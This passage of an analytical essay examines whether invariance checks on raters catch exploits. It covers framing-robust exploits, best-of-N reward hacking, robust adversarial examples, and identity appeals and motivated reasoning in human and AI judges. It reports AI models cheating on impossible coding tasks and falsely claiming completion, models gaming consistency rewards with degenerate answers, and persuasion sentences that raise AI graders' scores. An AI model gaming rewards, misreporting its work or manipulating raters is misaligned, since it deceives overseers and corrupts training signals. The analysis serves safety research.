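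This explains why wording changes verdicts, but it does not make the new verdicts correct. According to the report, the groups were equally good, and a writer's apparent belief in a stereotype is poor evidence against that. Leaked information helps a rater only if the author's word choice tends to track merit. A system trained on approval may write "90 percent survive" only because raters liked that phrasing. A checker can remove much of this ambiguity by telling the rater that a coin toss decided which version they read. The wording then gives no evidence of the author's opinion, so if it still affects the verdict, the rater cannot defend the change as an inference about the author.

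The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on other grounds, arguing that rationality can sometimes require people to respond to different framings of the same choice. Sher and McKenzie largely agree in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, but their reason is that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having an exact price in mind. Values can also conflict, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option is better by a person's own values, they can switch between them as the description changes without ever choosing a worse one.

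Incomplete preferences matter most when raters judge advice about values, such as whether to leave a steady job to care for a parent. Such advice may have a range of equally defensible scores. If the range is w points wide, two scores that differ by w or less may both be right. If they differ by more, at least one is wrong and lies outside the range by at least half the excess over w. Whether free buses would raise ridership is a factual question, so a rater who believes it in one presentation and denies it in another has been wrong once, whatever they value.

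### What "necessary" can mean

A verdict can be right even if the rater fails the check. The rater may judge the original answer correctly, then misjudge a clumsy paraphrase because they misunderstood it. The developer might use only the verdict on the original.

The defensible claim is about the whole set of verdicts. If a rater is right in every presentation, their verdicts must agree, provided that:

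- every version makes the same claims with the same support;
- the choice of version tells the rater nothing relevant to merit;
- merit is precise enough that only scores within the checker's tolerance of each other can all be right.

The claim follows logically from these conditions, so the only difficulty is meeting them, which can be hard even for short questions. Fluri and colleagues give two supposedly equivalent questions about whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports. One has the deadline "by 2035" and the other "before 2035", and a reader could reasonably think that only the first includes 2035. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand but accept that some may still describe different events. For a long argument, deciding whether two versions are equivalent can be as hard as judging the argument.

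A failed check is therefore a reason to re-examine both the rater and the rewritten text. Discarding every answer that fails can remove a sound answer and keep an exploit. Suppose that reordering the sound answer in the three-answer example had separated a conclusion from its evidence, and the rater had given this version 6.0 instead of 7.0. The sound answer's scores would then span 1.1 points, so the checker would discard it along with the fragile exploit and keep only the robust exploit.

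## How optimization favors inputs that survive the check

An invariance check only discards outputs, so its value depends on what an optimizer has produced. According to the selection argument, a strong enough search will end with an exploit that the check leaves in place. The argument has four premises:

- Existence: some framing-robust exploits exist.
- Reach: the optimizer's search produces some of them.
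- Score: they get better verdicts than honest outputs, which are outputs that raters approve because of their merit.
- Filter: the check removes only fragile exploits.

The optimizer doesn't have to respond to the check as long as it produces many outputs and the developer keeps, or trains on, the highest-scoring ones that pass.

### What fails if a premise is false

If the existence premise is false, every exploit fails under some change of framing, and a sufficiently varied check would catch them all. Any favorable verdict that passed would then depend on merit, so developers could safely search as hard as they liked.

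If the reach premise is false, framing-robust exploits exist but the optimizer never finds them, so the check works in practice for that optimizer. Reinforcement learning can miss exploits in this way because it strengthens behavior only after a model has tried it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played games in which a key usually worked and a hammer was occasionally the better choice. Where the models rarely tried the hammer, training cut the small probability they originally gave it by a quarter to a half. In the toy simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some actions had a trait that earned no reward itself but tended to occur in actions that did. Training made the trait more common, but it could not spread if no action displayed it.

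If the score premise is false, exploits appear but honest outputs beat them, and a longer search gives better results.

The premise that framing-robust exploits survive the check is nearly true by definition, because an exploit counts as framing-robust only if it still works after the check's changes. But each new kind of change a checker adds reclassifies some robust exploits as fragile, and a broad enough check might leave too few robust ones to matter. If the check also discards some honest outputs, the remaining exploits are more likely to be selected.

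### How the odds change with more draws

Suppose a system writes many independent answers to one prompt. Each has a 97.9 percent chance of being ordinary, a 2 percent chance of being a fragile exploit and a 0.1 percent chance of being a framing-robust one. Any exploit outscores every ordinary answer. The check discards all the fragile exploits and nothing else, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer that remains.

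If each draw has a chance q of being an exploit that can win, the chance that N draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Without the check, both kinds of exploit can win, so q is 0.021. With the check, q is 0.001.

| Answers drawn | Exploit wins without the check | Exploit wins with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 88% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

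The check helps most when the optimizer makes few draws. It removes about 95 percent of the risk that an exploit wins with ten draws, but less than 1 percent with 5,000. With the check, the optimizer needs about 21 times as many draws to reach the same risk, so an exploit becomes more likely than not to win at 693 draws instead of 33.

The check also changes which exploits win. Most winning exploits would be fragile without it, because fragile exploits are 20 times as common as framing-robust ones. Once the check is applied, every winning exploit is framing-robust, so repeating the check on the winners would flag none of them.

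The percentages are invented, and the result depends on two simplifications. One is that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that only one prompt in ten allows a framing-robust exploit, and that 1 percent of the answers to those prompts are such exploits. The overall rate is still 0.1 percent, and the risk with ten draws is about 1 percent, as before. But with 1,000 draws the risk is 10 percent rather than 63 percent, because nine prompts in ten are safe however many answers are drawn.

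The other simplification is that the rates stay fixed. This holds for best-of-N selection, where the model does not change between draws, but training makes rewarded outputs more common. If each round of training doubled the odds of a framing-robust exploit relative to an ordinary answer, and the check kept fragile exploits from earning any reward, robust exploits would rise from 0.1 percent to about half of outputs in ten rounds.

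### When exploits outscore honest answers

The argument only requires that the best exploits beat the best honest answers once the search is large. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this happens for problems with known answers. They treat best-of-N selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

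Suppose the scores of correct responses follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect responses follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The two highest scores are therefore about equal when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives the turnover point

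n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, searching over more responses first improves the selected answer and then makes it worse. For example, if the standard deviation of the incorrect scores is half a point larger, the decline starts at about seven responses when their mean is one point lower, and at about 3,000 when it is two points lower. These estimates are rough because the formula behind them ignores how common each group is, so rare exploits would take over later than it predicts.

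The same reasoning suggests that optimization can favor exploits even if most of them score poorly. Most answers padded with irrelevant studies might look clumsy to a rater, but a long search will still favor padding if the most impressive padded answer outscores the best honest one.

A longer search doesn't always make the chosen answer worse, even when scores contain bias. Suppose an answer's score is its merit plus its constant bias, and the two vary independently along bell curves of equal width. A longer search will then, on average, select an answer with more merit and more bias, each accounting for half of its lead over a typical answer. A longer search reduces merit when bias produces more extreme scores than merit does, or when sacrificing merit is an easy way to raise the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns, in which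 quality improves steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or declines from the start.

The decline can begin early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, about the level of disagreement in real preference data. Best-of-N selection got worse once N passed 16.

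Developers can respond by searching less hard. Yano and his coauthors propose a rule for stopping before the turnover. The rule estimates the two bell curves from the scores alone and assumes that the group with the higher average is correct, so it would fail where exploits usually outscore honest answers. Developers can also choose a candidate at random, giving high scorers better odds, instead of always taking the top one. This helped modestly with 75 candidates in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots. Unlike an invariance check, a weaker search lowers the risk from framing-robust exploits as well as fragile ones, but it may also miss some of the best honest answers.

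### Robust exploits of image classifiers

Image classifiers are a historical example where all four premises hold. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Early adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved or the picture became noisy, which suggested that real-world systems might not be at much risk.

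Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by including the changes in the search. Earlier methods turned an image x into an altered image x′ that maximized the probability of a chosen wrong label y. The new method, Expectation Over Transformation, starts with a set of transformations T, such as rotations and changes in brightness. It then looks for the x′ that maximizes

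average over t in T of [log P(y | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t(x′) is the altered image after transformation t. The first term is high when the classifier still gives the wrong label after the transformation. The second subtracts a penalty for visible differences from the original, and λ sets the penalty's size. At each step, a computer samples some transformations, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the average, and adjusts the pixels accordingly.

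The researchers altered 1,000 photographs to make a classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. They tested each altered photograph under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the unaltered photographs.

They also printed two solid objects with altered surfaces, a turtle meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball meant to pass for an espresso, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59, a baseball in 10, and something else in 31. The search used only a crude simulation of cameras, lighting and printing errors, so optimization can produce inputs that survive a test without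 an exact model of the test's conditions.

Some of these exploits were more robust than others. Suppose a checker takes four photographs of the turtle and accepts the label only if all four agree. If the photographs are independent trials, the chance that all four are labeled "rifle" is about 45 percent, since 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45. For an altered image that works 96.4 percent of the time, the same chance is 86 percent. Requiring more photographs to agree would catch more of both. But a checker who took many photographs and accepted the majority label would call the turtle a rifle almost every time.

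Athalye and colleagues also found that an exploit generally has to alter an input more to survive a check that uses a larger set of transformations. For instance, an image needs less alteration to survive rotation alone than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. By their measure of color difference, the altered surfaces of their simulated 3D objects differed from the originals about 100 times as much as the altered flat images did. Some of the altered images and objects looked odd enough that a person inspecting them might notice.

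Under a wider check, fewer text exploits might survive, or those that do might be more conspicuous. If widening the check cut the rate of framing-robust exploits in the earlier arithmetic from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the optimizer would need about 6,900 draws for an even chance of success instead of 693. But a check can be too wide. Replacing every pixel of an image with a random value would remove any alteration, but it would also destroy the original image. Similarly, a paraphrase loose enough to destroy every exploit might also destroy the evidence and reasoning that give an honest answer its merit.

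### How far the analogy extends to people

The turtle is little evidence that people have similar flaws, because it exposed a mistake by one classifier, and no human would mistake a toy turtle for a rifle. The search was also far easier than a search for inputs that fool people would be. The researchers could calculate how every pixel affected the classifier's output (the gradient), which nobody can do for a human rater. They could also query the classifier as often as they liked, whereas a rater gives few verdicts, gets tired and may learn to recognize a trick.

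A reward model removes some of these obstacles because it predicts raters' verdicts, has gradients and can score any number of outputs. Athalye and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used a substitute model in a similar way. The attacker found inputs that fooled the substitute, then tried them on a classifier whose workings the attacker could not see. An exploit of a reward model will fool people only if the model has learned a weakness that people have. If the model just mispredicts what raters like, raters will give the exploit a low score despite its high score from the model.

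Later work on defenses bears more directly on invariance checks. Several developers had tried to protect classifiers by randomly transforming each image before classifying it. Athalye and others then used Expectation Over Transformation to defeat several of these published defenses. Randomizing the presentation stops attacks prepared for a single presentation, but an attacker can still succeed by optimizing the average result across presentations.

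Training could have a similar effect without an attacker. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, compares two ways for an AI system to earn reward. It can learn separate skills for each kind of task, or it can reason about how the grading works, which may help in many tasks at once. In the model, more varied training tasks favor reasoning about the grading, even if it starts out rare, as long as it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested this framework in several reinforcement learning setups.

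If developers collect verdicts under many wordings, orders and moods, an exploit that works under all of them has a similar advantage over one that works under only a few. But honest answers have this advantage too. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well between tasks without any thought about reward. Varied presentations therefore disadvantage fragile exploits without favoring honest answers over robust exploits. The toy model also relies on assumptions that its author calls unrealistic, including that learning one strategy never helps with the other.

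### When consistency becomes the target

A consistency check can be informative until someone optimizes for it. Forecasting is a good place to test this, because the correct answers eventually become known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to a range of language models that estimated the probability of future events. The paraphrase check requires the same probability for two wordings of a question. A conditional-probability check requires that

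P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

The researchers measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could be certain of making by betting against a model's contradictory forecasts. They measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, which is lower for better forecasters. A positive correlation between the two means that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate:

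| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency correlated with accuracy overall, but the paraphrase check, the closest to an invariance check on a rater, predicted accuracy much less well than the conditional-probability check. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a test of college-level knowledge correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions, so the ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than a general test of ability.

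The researchers then tried to make a forecaster more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, such as whether an event would happen and whether it would not, and adjusted the answers until they no longer contradicted each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system targeted, but they were not reliably more accurate or better on other checks. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions of the system because of the cost. They note that a forecaster could pass three of their checks, including the paraphrase check, by always answering 50 percent, but they expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a coherent picture of the world.

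Training directly for consistency can have worse effects. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to give matching answers to paraphrased questions about medical images. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding training on the correct answers prevented this. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model earned reward when its repeated attempts at a science problem agreed. It ended up answering 0 regardless of the problem, even after its working had reached the correct answer, and it received full reward.

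Consistency training sometimes improves accuracy. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), rewarding a system only for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions also made its answers to trivia questions more accurate. The paper's explanation is that a correct answer tends to recur across wordings, while an invented one changes. This fits a theoretical result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that rewarding agreement with the majority pushes a model toward certainty in whichever answer it already favors. Accuracy improves if that answer is usually right, but a model that favors a wrong answer becomes consistently wrong.

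The link between consistency and accuracy also differs between larger and smaller models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often models kept the same answer when questions were paraphrased. Consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.79 among larger models but at −0.51 among smaller ones, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

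In all these experiments, the optimizer changed the system giving the answers rather than the outputs that a human rater reads. The closest human parallel would be a developer paying raters bonuses for consistency. Raters could earn the bonus by judging more carefully or by giving every answer the same score.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Human review also selects which errors survive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss plans to have AI systems research how to make more powerful AI safe. They argue that training a system on human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to sabotage the research.

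Suppose a system's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 90 and miss 10. Training against the errors they catch reduces those 90 to 10 and leaves the 10 they miss unchanged. The total falls from 100 to 20, but reviewers now miss half of the errors instead of a tenth. The reports have improved, but the reviewers' approval is now less informative about the remaining errors.

If the number of missed errors stays at 10, training hasn't made the reports more dangerous, unless people start trusting them more than they should. The number will rise if missed errors help a report win approval, for example by making weak results look strong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that optimization could make errors progressively harder to spot, but they didn't run an experiment to test this. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5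 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. People caught these errors, so the figures don't show how many others went unnoticed. To find out, the researchers propose an exercise in which one team prompts an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them.

They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't, which reviewers may not think to look for. In one of their examples, a system writing a test for scheming names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Rewording the report would not help a reviewer who never considers file names.

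The evidence for a conclusion may also be less independent than it looks. Ten papers that all find a model safe are much less reassuring if they share one mistaken assumption. Likewise, four matching scores from one rater in an invariance check shouldn't count as four independent judgments, because the rater may have used the same rule of thumb each time.

In many fields, later events expose mistakes that reviewers miss. For example, a city that abolishes bus fares can count its passengers a year later. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on the safety of advanced AI lacks a safe way to learn from such mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

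## Appeals to the rater's identity

The selection argument requires that some bad reasons for approval still persuade raters when the wording, order and mood change. A rater's political party, profession and self-image usually stay the same through those changes, so appeals to them are obvious candidates.

An identity appeal ties a claim to a group the rater belongs to, or to a self-image the rater values. Rejecting the claim then feels slightly disloyal to the group or inconsistent with that self-image. For example, the bus fare answer might add that nearly every council member from the rater's party supports free buses, and that the party exists to stand up for working people. Or it might mention that people who think for themselves usually end up supporting free buses. Unlike plain flattery, which praises the rater whatever they decide, the last example praises only raters who agree.

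"The party supports this" is part of the answer's content, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep it.

### Party over policy

The best-known evidence comes from psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). In the first of four experiments, 72 liberal and conservative college students read what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare plan. A generous version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing. A stringent version paid $250 a month for a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and no food stamps or housing help. No real program at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

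Cohen also varied the plan's supporters. Some students read that 95 percent of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported it, along with 10 percent of Republicans. Others read the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor):

| Plan and supporters | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
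| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Both groups supported whichever plan their party supported. Overall, liberals did not prefer the generous plan and conservatives did not prefer the stringent one. Each number is based on only about nine students, so the exact values are uncertain, but the later experiments found the same pattern.

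The students could tell the plans apart. In the second experiment, liberals who read nothing about the parties rated the generous plan 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. When told that Democrats backed the stringent plan and Republicans the generous one, liberals rated the stringent plan 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Students who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who knew little. In the third experiment, conservatives saw both plans side by side, and their preferences reversed in the same way.

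Students who knew the parties' positions remembered as many details as those who didn't, so careless reading doesn't explain these results. In the fourth experiment, 49 liberals read about a job training program and then wrote an editorial that they thought would reach policymakers. Without party information, 76 percent wrote in favor. Among those who read that Democrats opposed the program, 71 percent wrote against it. These students had thought about the program, but their party's position had shaped what they took it to be. The program offered training and a job, according to the report, but 54 percent of them described something mostly harsh, such as menial work, compared with 16 percent of the others.

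The students underestimated this influence. In the first experiment, they rated how much various factors had shaped their opinion, again from 1 to 7. They gave the plan's details 5.71 and their own philosophy of government 5.88, but the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. They saw more influence on other people. In the fourth experiment, they rated the effect of party lawmakers as 3.43 on themselves, 5.24 on the average Democrat at their college and 5.61 on the average Republican. A checker who asks raters to explain their verdicts is therefore unlikely to learn that the party influenced them.

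### Larger and later tests

Later researchers have confirmed that party cues (information about where a party or its leaders stand) change people's opinions. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope found that many Republicans followed Donald Trump's stated position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

The effects are often smaller than those Cohen found. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* concerns proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, people in both parties supported the idea about 0.4 points more when the information came from someone in their own party instead of the other one.

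Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found no evidence that a cue from a party leader weakens the effect of arguments, although Cohen's results might suggest that it would. Their study, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side from the message. The leader's position changed opinions, often by more than the message did, but people seemed to add the two together as separate pieces of information. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with additional checks and reached the same result.

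An identity appeal looks like the constant bias b in the simple model of a rater's score. It adds points, but the quality of the argument still affects the score. A rater with a party loyalty may still prefer a strong argument to a weak one when both carry the same endorsement. But the endorsement can add more points than a stronger argument would, so a weak answer with the right endorsement can outscore a strong answer without it.

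### One appeal through the check

Suppose an AI system's answer includes the false claim that free buses would pay for themselves within two years. The answer also mentions that nearly all the Democrats on the council support the plan, and the rater is a committed Democrat. The rater gives it a high score. If the endorsement is doing the work, the score should respond to an invariance check as follows:

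| Change | Predicted effect on the score | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Almost none | Partly |
| Endorsement moved from the start to the end | A modest drop | Not by Cohen |
| Same text on another day | Almost none | Partly |
| Better or worse mood | Almost none | Not directly |

The prediction about paraphrase has some support. Cohen's early experiments included quotations from politicians, so students might have been responding to the rhetoric. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, he dropped the quotations and gave only the percentages. Support for the generous plan was 5.20 without party information and 4.07 when Democrats opposed it. The party cue still had an effect after a change much bigger than a paraphrase, although different students read each version.

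Reordering is the change most likely to weaken the appeal. If a party's position works by influencing how people understand a policy, it should have less effect once they have read the details and formed their own understanding. Cohen did not test this by moving the cue within the text.

The closest evidence on whether the effect lasts until another day is a survey of 773 Americans by Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*. Participants read about five policies, sometimes with the positions of Trump and Barack Obama. These cues moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and about half of that effect remained three days later. The effect also lasted among participants who had given no opinion the first time, so memory of an earlier answer could not explain it. The follow-up measured the remaining effect of a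 cue read days before, whereas a rater in an invariance check reads the endorsement again, so more of the effect should remain.

Mood should matter little, because a rater who is a Democrat remains one whether tired or cheerful. However, none of these researchers changed anyone's mood, and an anxious rater may cling more tightly to the party. In the nearest test, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which getting people to think harder did not in itself weaken the effect of party cues. Waiting until a rater is fresh and attentive may therefore not help much.

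### When a party's position is good evidence

Following a party can be reasonable, since few people have time to study every policy, while a party can pay experts to do so. Ferrari (2026) explains in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* that voters may take a party's support as a sign that a policy serves aims they share. On a less charitable account, people support their party's policies the way sports fans support a team, and then look for reasons.

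It is hard to tell which account is right. Coppock (2025) argues that both make the same predictions about how the effects of party cues vary. Tappin and McKay found that giving people details about a policy weakened the cue's effect, as one would expect if people use parties to fill gaps in their knowledge. But NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) notes in its summary of the work that some people may search the details for new hints about what their group believes.

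Ferrari warned some of the 798 participants that their party's members of Congress sometimes support policies that many of the party's voters would reject after careful thought. When Republicans in Congress supported a policy, the warning reduced the cue's effect by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and 6 points among Democrats, though the result for Democrats was only marginally significant. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect. Warning raters might therefore reduce the influence of an identity appeal, but a developer couldn't rely on it.

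The counterfactual definition of an exploit lets us judge particular endorsements without knowing what the rater was thinking. A party's support for a policy is good evidence if it is genuine and the party would have withheld it had the policy lacked what the rater cares about. It is more useful when the rater knows little else, and when the question is whether a policy fits the party's values rather than how many people will ride the bus. Details the rater can see that clearly point the other way should usually count for more than the endorsement. The liberals in Cohen's study could see that the stringent plan paid $250 a month. They might have reasoned that Democrats backed it because the alternative was even worse, but that excuse is weaker in the experiment that showed both plans side by side.

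"Most Democrats support this" can be evidence about a policy, but "a real Democrat would support this" pressures the rater to be loyal without adding any evidence. Even a true endorsement can lose its value as evidence if training teaches a system to mention endorsements only when they raise scores.

### Raters from different groups

An appeal that wins over Democrats should put off Republicans, so a developer could show the same answer to both groups and check whether their ratings diverge. In Cohen's first experiment, liberals rated the stringent plan 5.70 when it had Democratic backing, while conservatives rated it 3.00. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of public health messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, similarly found that an endorsement from Trump polarized responses, whereas expert guidance and nonpartisan information rarely did.

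Across four experiments, *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* found that both groups were about equally receptive to such cues on most measures. Neither group can therefore serve as a neutral baseline, so a developer has to compare their verdicts, which works because the two groups lean in opposite directions. A split is only a reason to look more closely, since people also disagree when their values differ.

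Averaging the two groups' verdicts wouldn't always cancel the bias. Across all the students in Cohen's first experiment, the generous plan scored 3.88 when Democrats backed it and 4.94 when Republicans did. Each party was more persuasive when it took a position people didn't expect from it. Cohen had not predicted this, and one explanation he suggests is that people trust speakers who argue against their own apparent bias. An optimizer could exploit this by naming the least expected supporter.

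A more serious problem is that an optimizer could appeal to an identity that the whole pool shares. Everyone in the pool has agreed to judge answers carefully, and most of them probably like to think that they do. The bus fare answer might include the sentence "A careful evaluator will appreciate that this analysis avoids easy slogans." Recruiting raters from more parties, countries or professions would not expose this appeal, because the new raters would see themselves as careful too. (Moral reframing, which adapts an argument to a reader's values, has had weak results in AI persuasion, so not every appeal to who people are is equally promising.)

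### Identity appeals to AI judges

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the "careful rater" appeal on AI models instead of people. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics tests. They asked 14 language models to score each solution from 0 to 5, then added persuasive sentences of seven types and asked again. The identity appeals linked approval to the judge's role. One told the judge that it was expected to accept the solution to "maintain your identity as a reliable and precise model".

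The appeals did not correct the mathematics, so a fair judge had no reason to raise the score. For the four judges the researchers examined most closely, identity appeals raised the average score in 20 of 24 combinations of judge and test, by an average of 2.33 percent across those 20. On one test, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo's average rose from 4.20 to 4.37. Asking a judge to agree with its own past verdicts had a larger effect, at 3.55 percent, and combining this with identity appeals raised one model's scores by 5.8 to 10.6 percent.

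The effect also persisted when one judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, seeing each pair in both orders. Adding an identity appeal to one set of solutions raised its share of wins from 36 to 41.5 percent, enough to overtake the other set. Telling this judge to ignore attempts at persuasion did not stop identity appeals from working, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse.

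These results are weak evidence about human raters. A model may raise its score because it treats the added sentence as an instruction, without having any self-image to protect. The increases were also small. Hwang and colleagues compared the altered solutions only with the originals, not with versions containing a neutral extra sentence, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence. They also suggest that trained human evaluators may recognize such tactics and discount them. GPT-4o gave lower scores on four of the six tests when the solutions included an identity appeal, so a clumsy appeal can backfire even with a model.

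## Conclusions the rater wants to reach

A rater can want a conclusion to be true for reasons other than group loyalty. A bus commuter who would save money if the city abolished fares may want to hear that it should, and someone who has just quarreled with their sister may want to hear that she was at fault. An optimizer that picks up on such wishes can write answers that make the welcome conclusion easy to accept.

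Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The standard account, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants one particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed.

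The bias enters while people look for reasons. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will do well academically may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and may come up with theories about why their personality suits them to study. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

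An AI system's answer can give raters a case for a conclusion they already want to reach. For example, a bus rider whose only argument for free buses is saving money may read an answer that cites eighteen studies. The studies are irrelevant, but they give the rider a respectable reason to agree. The effect of such an answer is limited, because in Kunda's account people often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. The optimizer still has to find a justification the rater will accept, but this should be easier than convincing a neutral reader, because the rater wants to agree.

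Wishes can affect what people remember, what they look up and how they judge what they find. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), the evidence is clearest for the effect on judgment. People may hold welcome and unwelcome information to different standards, or they may accept welcome information quickly and examine unwelcome information closely. Quick acceptance helps an optimizer, because a rater who stops reading critically will miss even ordinary mistakes.

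Asking raters to be accurate helps only sometimes. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. This worked only if they were told before they saw the information. It also didn't reduce errors that people had no better method for avoiding.

### Why the wish can outlast a rewording

A faithful paraphrase keeps an answer's conclusion and its support, so a rater who wanted the conclusion still wants it and has the same excuse for accepting it. The rater will often still want it on another day. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is most likely when a conclusion bears on how people see themselves. For example, a report that coffee is unhealthy may bother people who see themselves as coffee drinkers, and a better mood won't change how they see themselves. Some wishes pass quickly.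 A rater who wants to finish before lunch may welcome any answer that looks complete, and a second reading in the afternoon could expose this bias.

A Swedish experiment directly tested one change in rater state, time pressure. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave 1,207 people tables of invented data and asked what the data showed. Some had 45 seconds per table and others had as long as they liked. People who saw themselves more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that crime fell in places that took in refugees. People who valued equality over free choice in hiring were 13 points less likely to read a table correctly when it showed that companies with gender quotas made less profit. Time pressure left people feeling more stressed and cut the median response time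 from 56 seconds to 32, but it did not change how much their views affected their reading.

Some changes in presentation do weaken the effect. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people an invented study of German towns, some of which had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In one version, support for Islamic extremism had grown in 181 of the 242 towns with relaxed rules and in 87 of the 104 towns with unchanged rules. The count is higher for the towns with relaxed rules, but the share is lower, at 75 percent compared with 84 percent. People did better when the correct reading suited their ideology. Written instructions on how to work out the answer reduced this bias only slightly, but printing percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

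The percentages follow from the counts, so an invariance check could include this change, and it would catch many of the misreadings. Rewording only the sentences around the table probably wouldn't catch many. Making the evidence easy to read seems to matter more than making it look different, though easier numbers don't always help. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Baker and others that used tables with more obvious differences between the groups. People solved more of the problems, but their bias shrank only a little.

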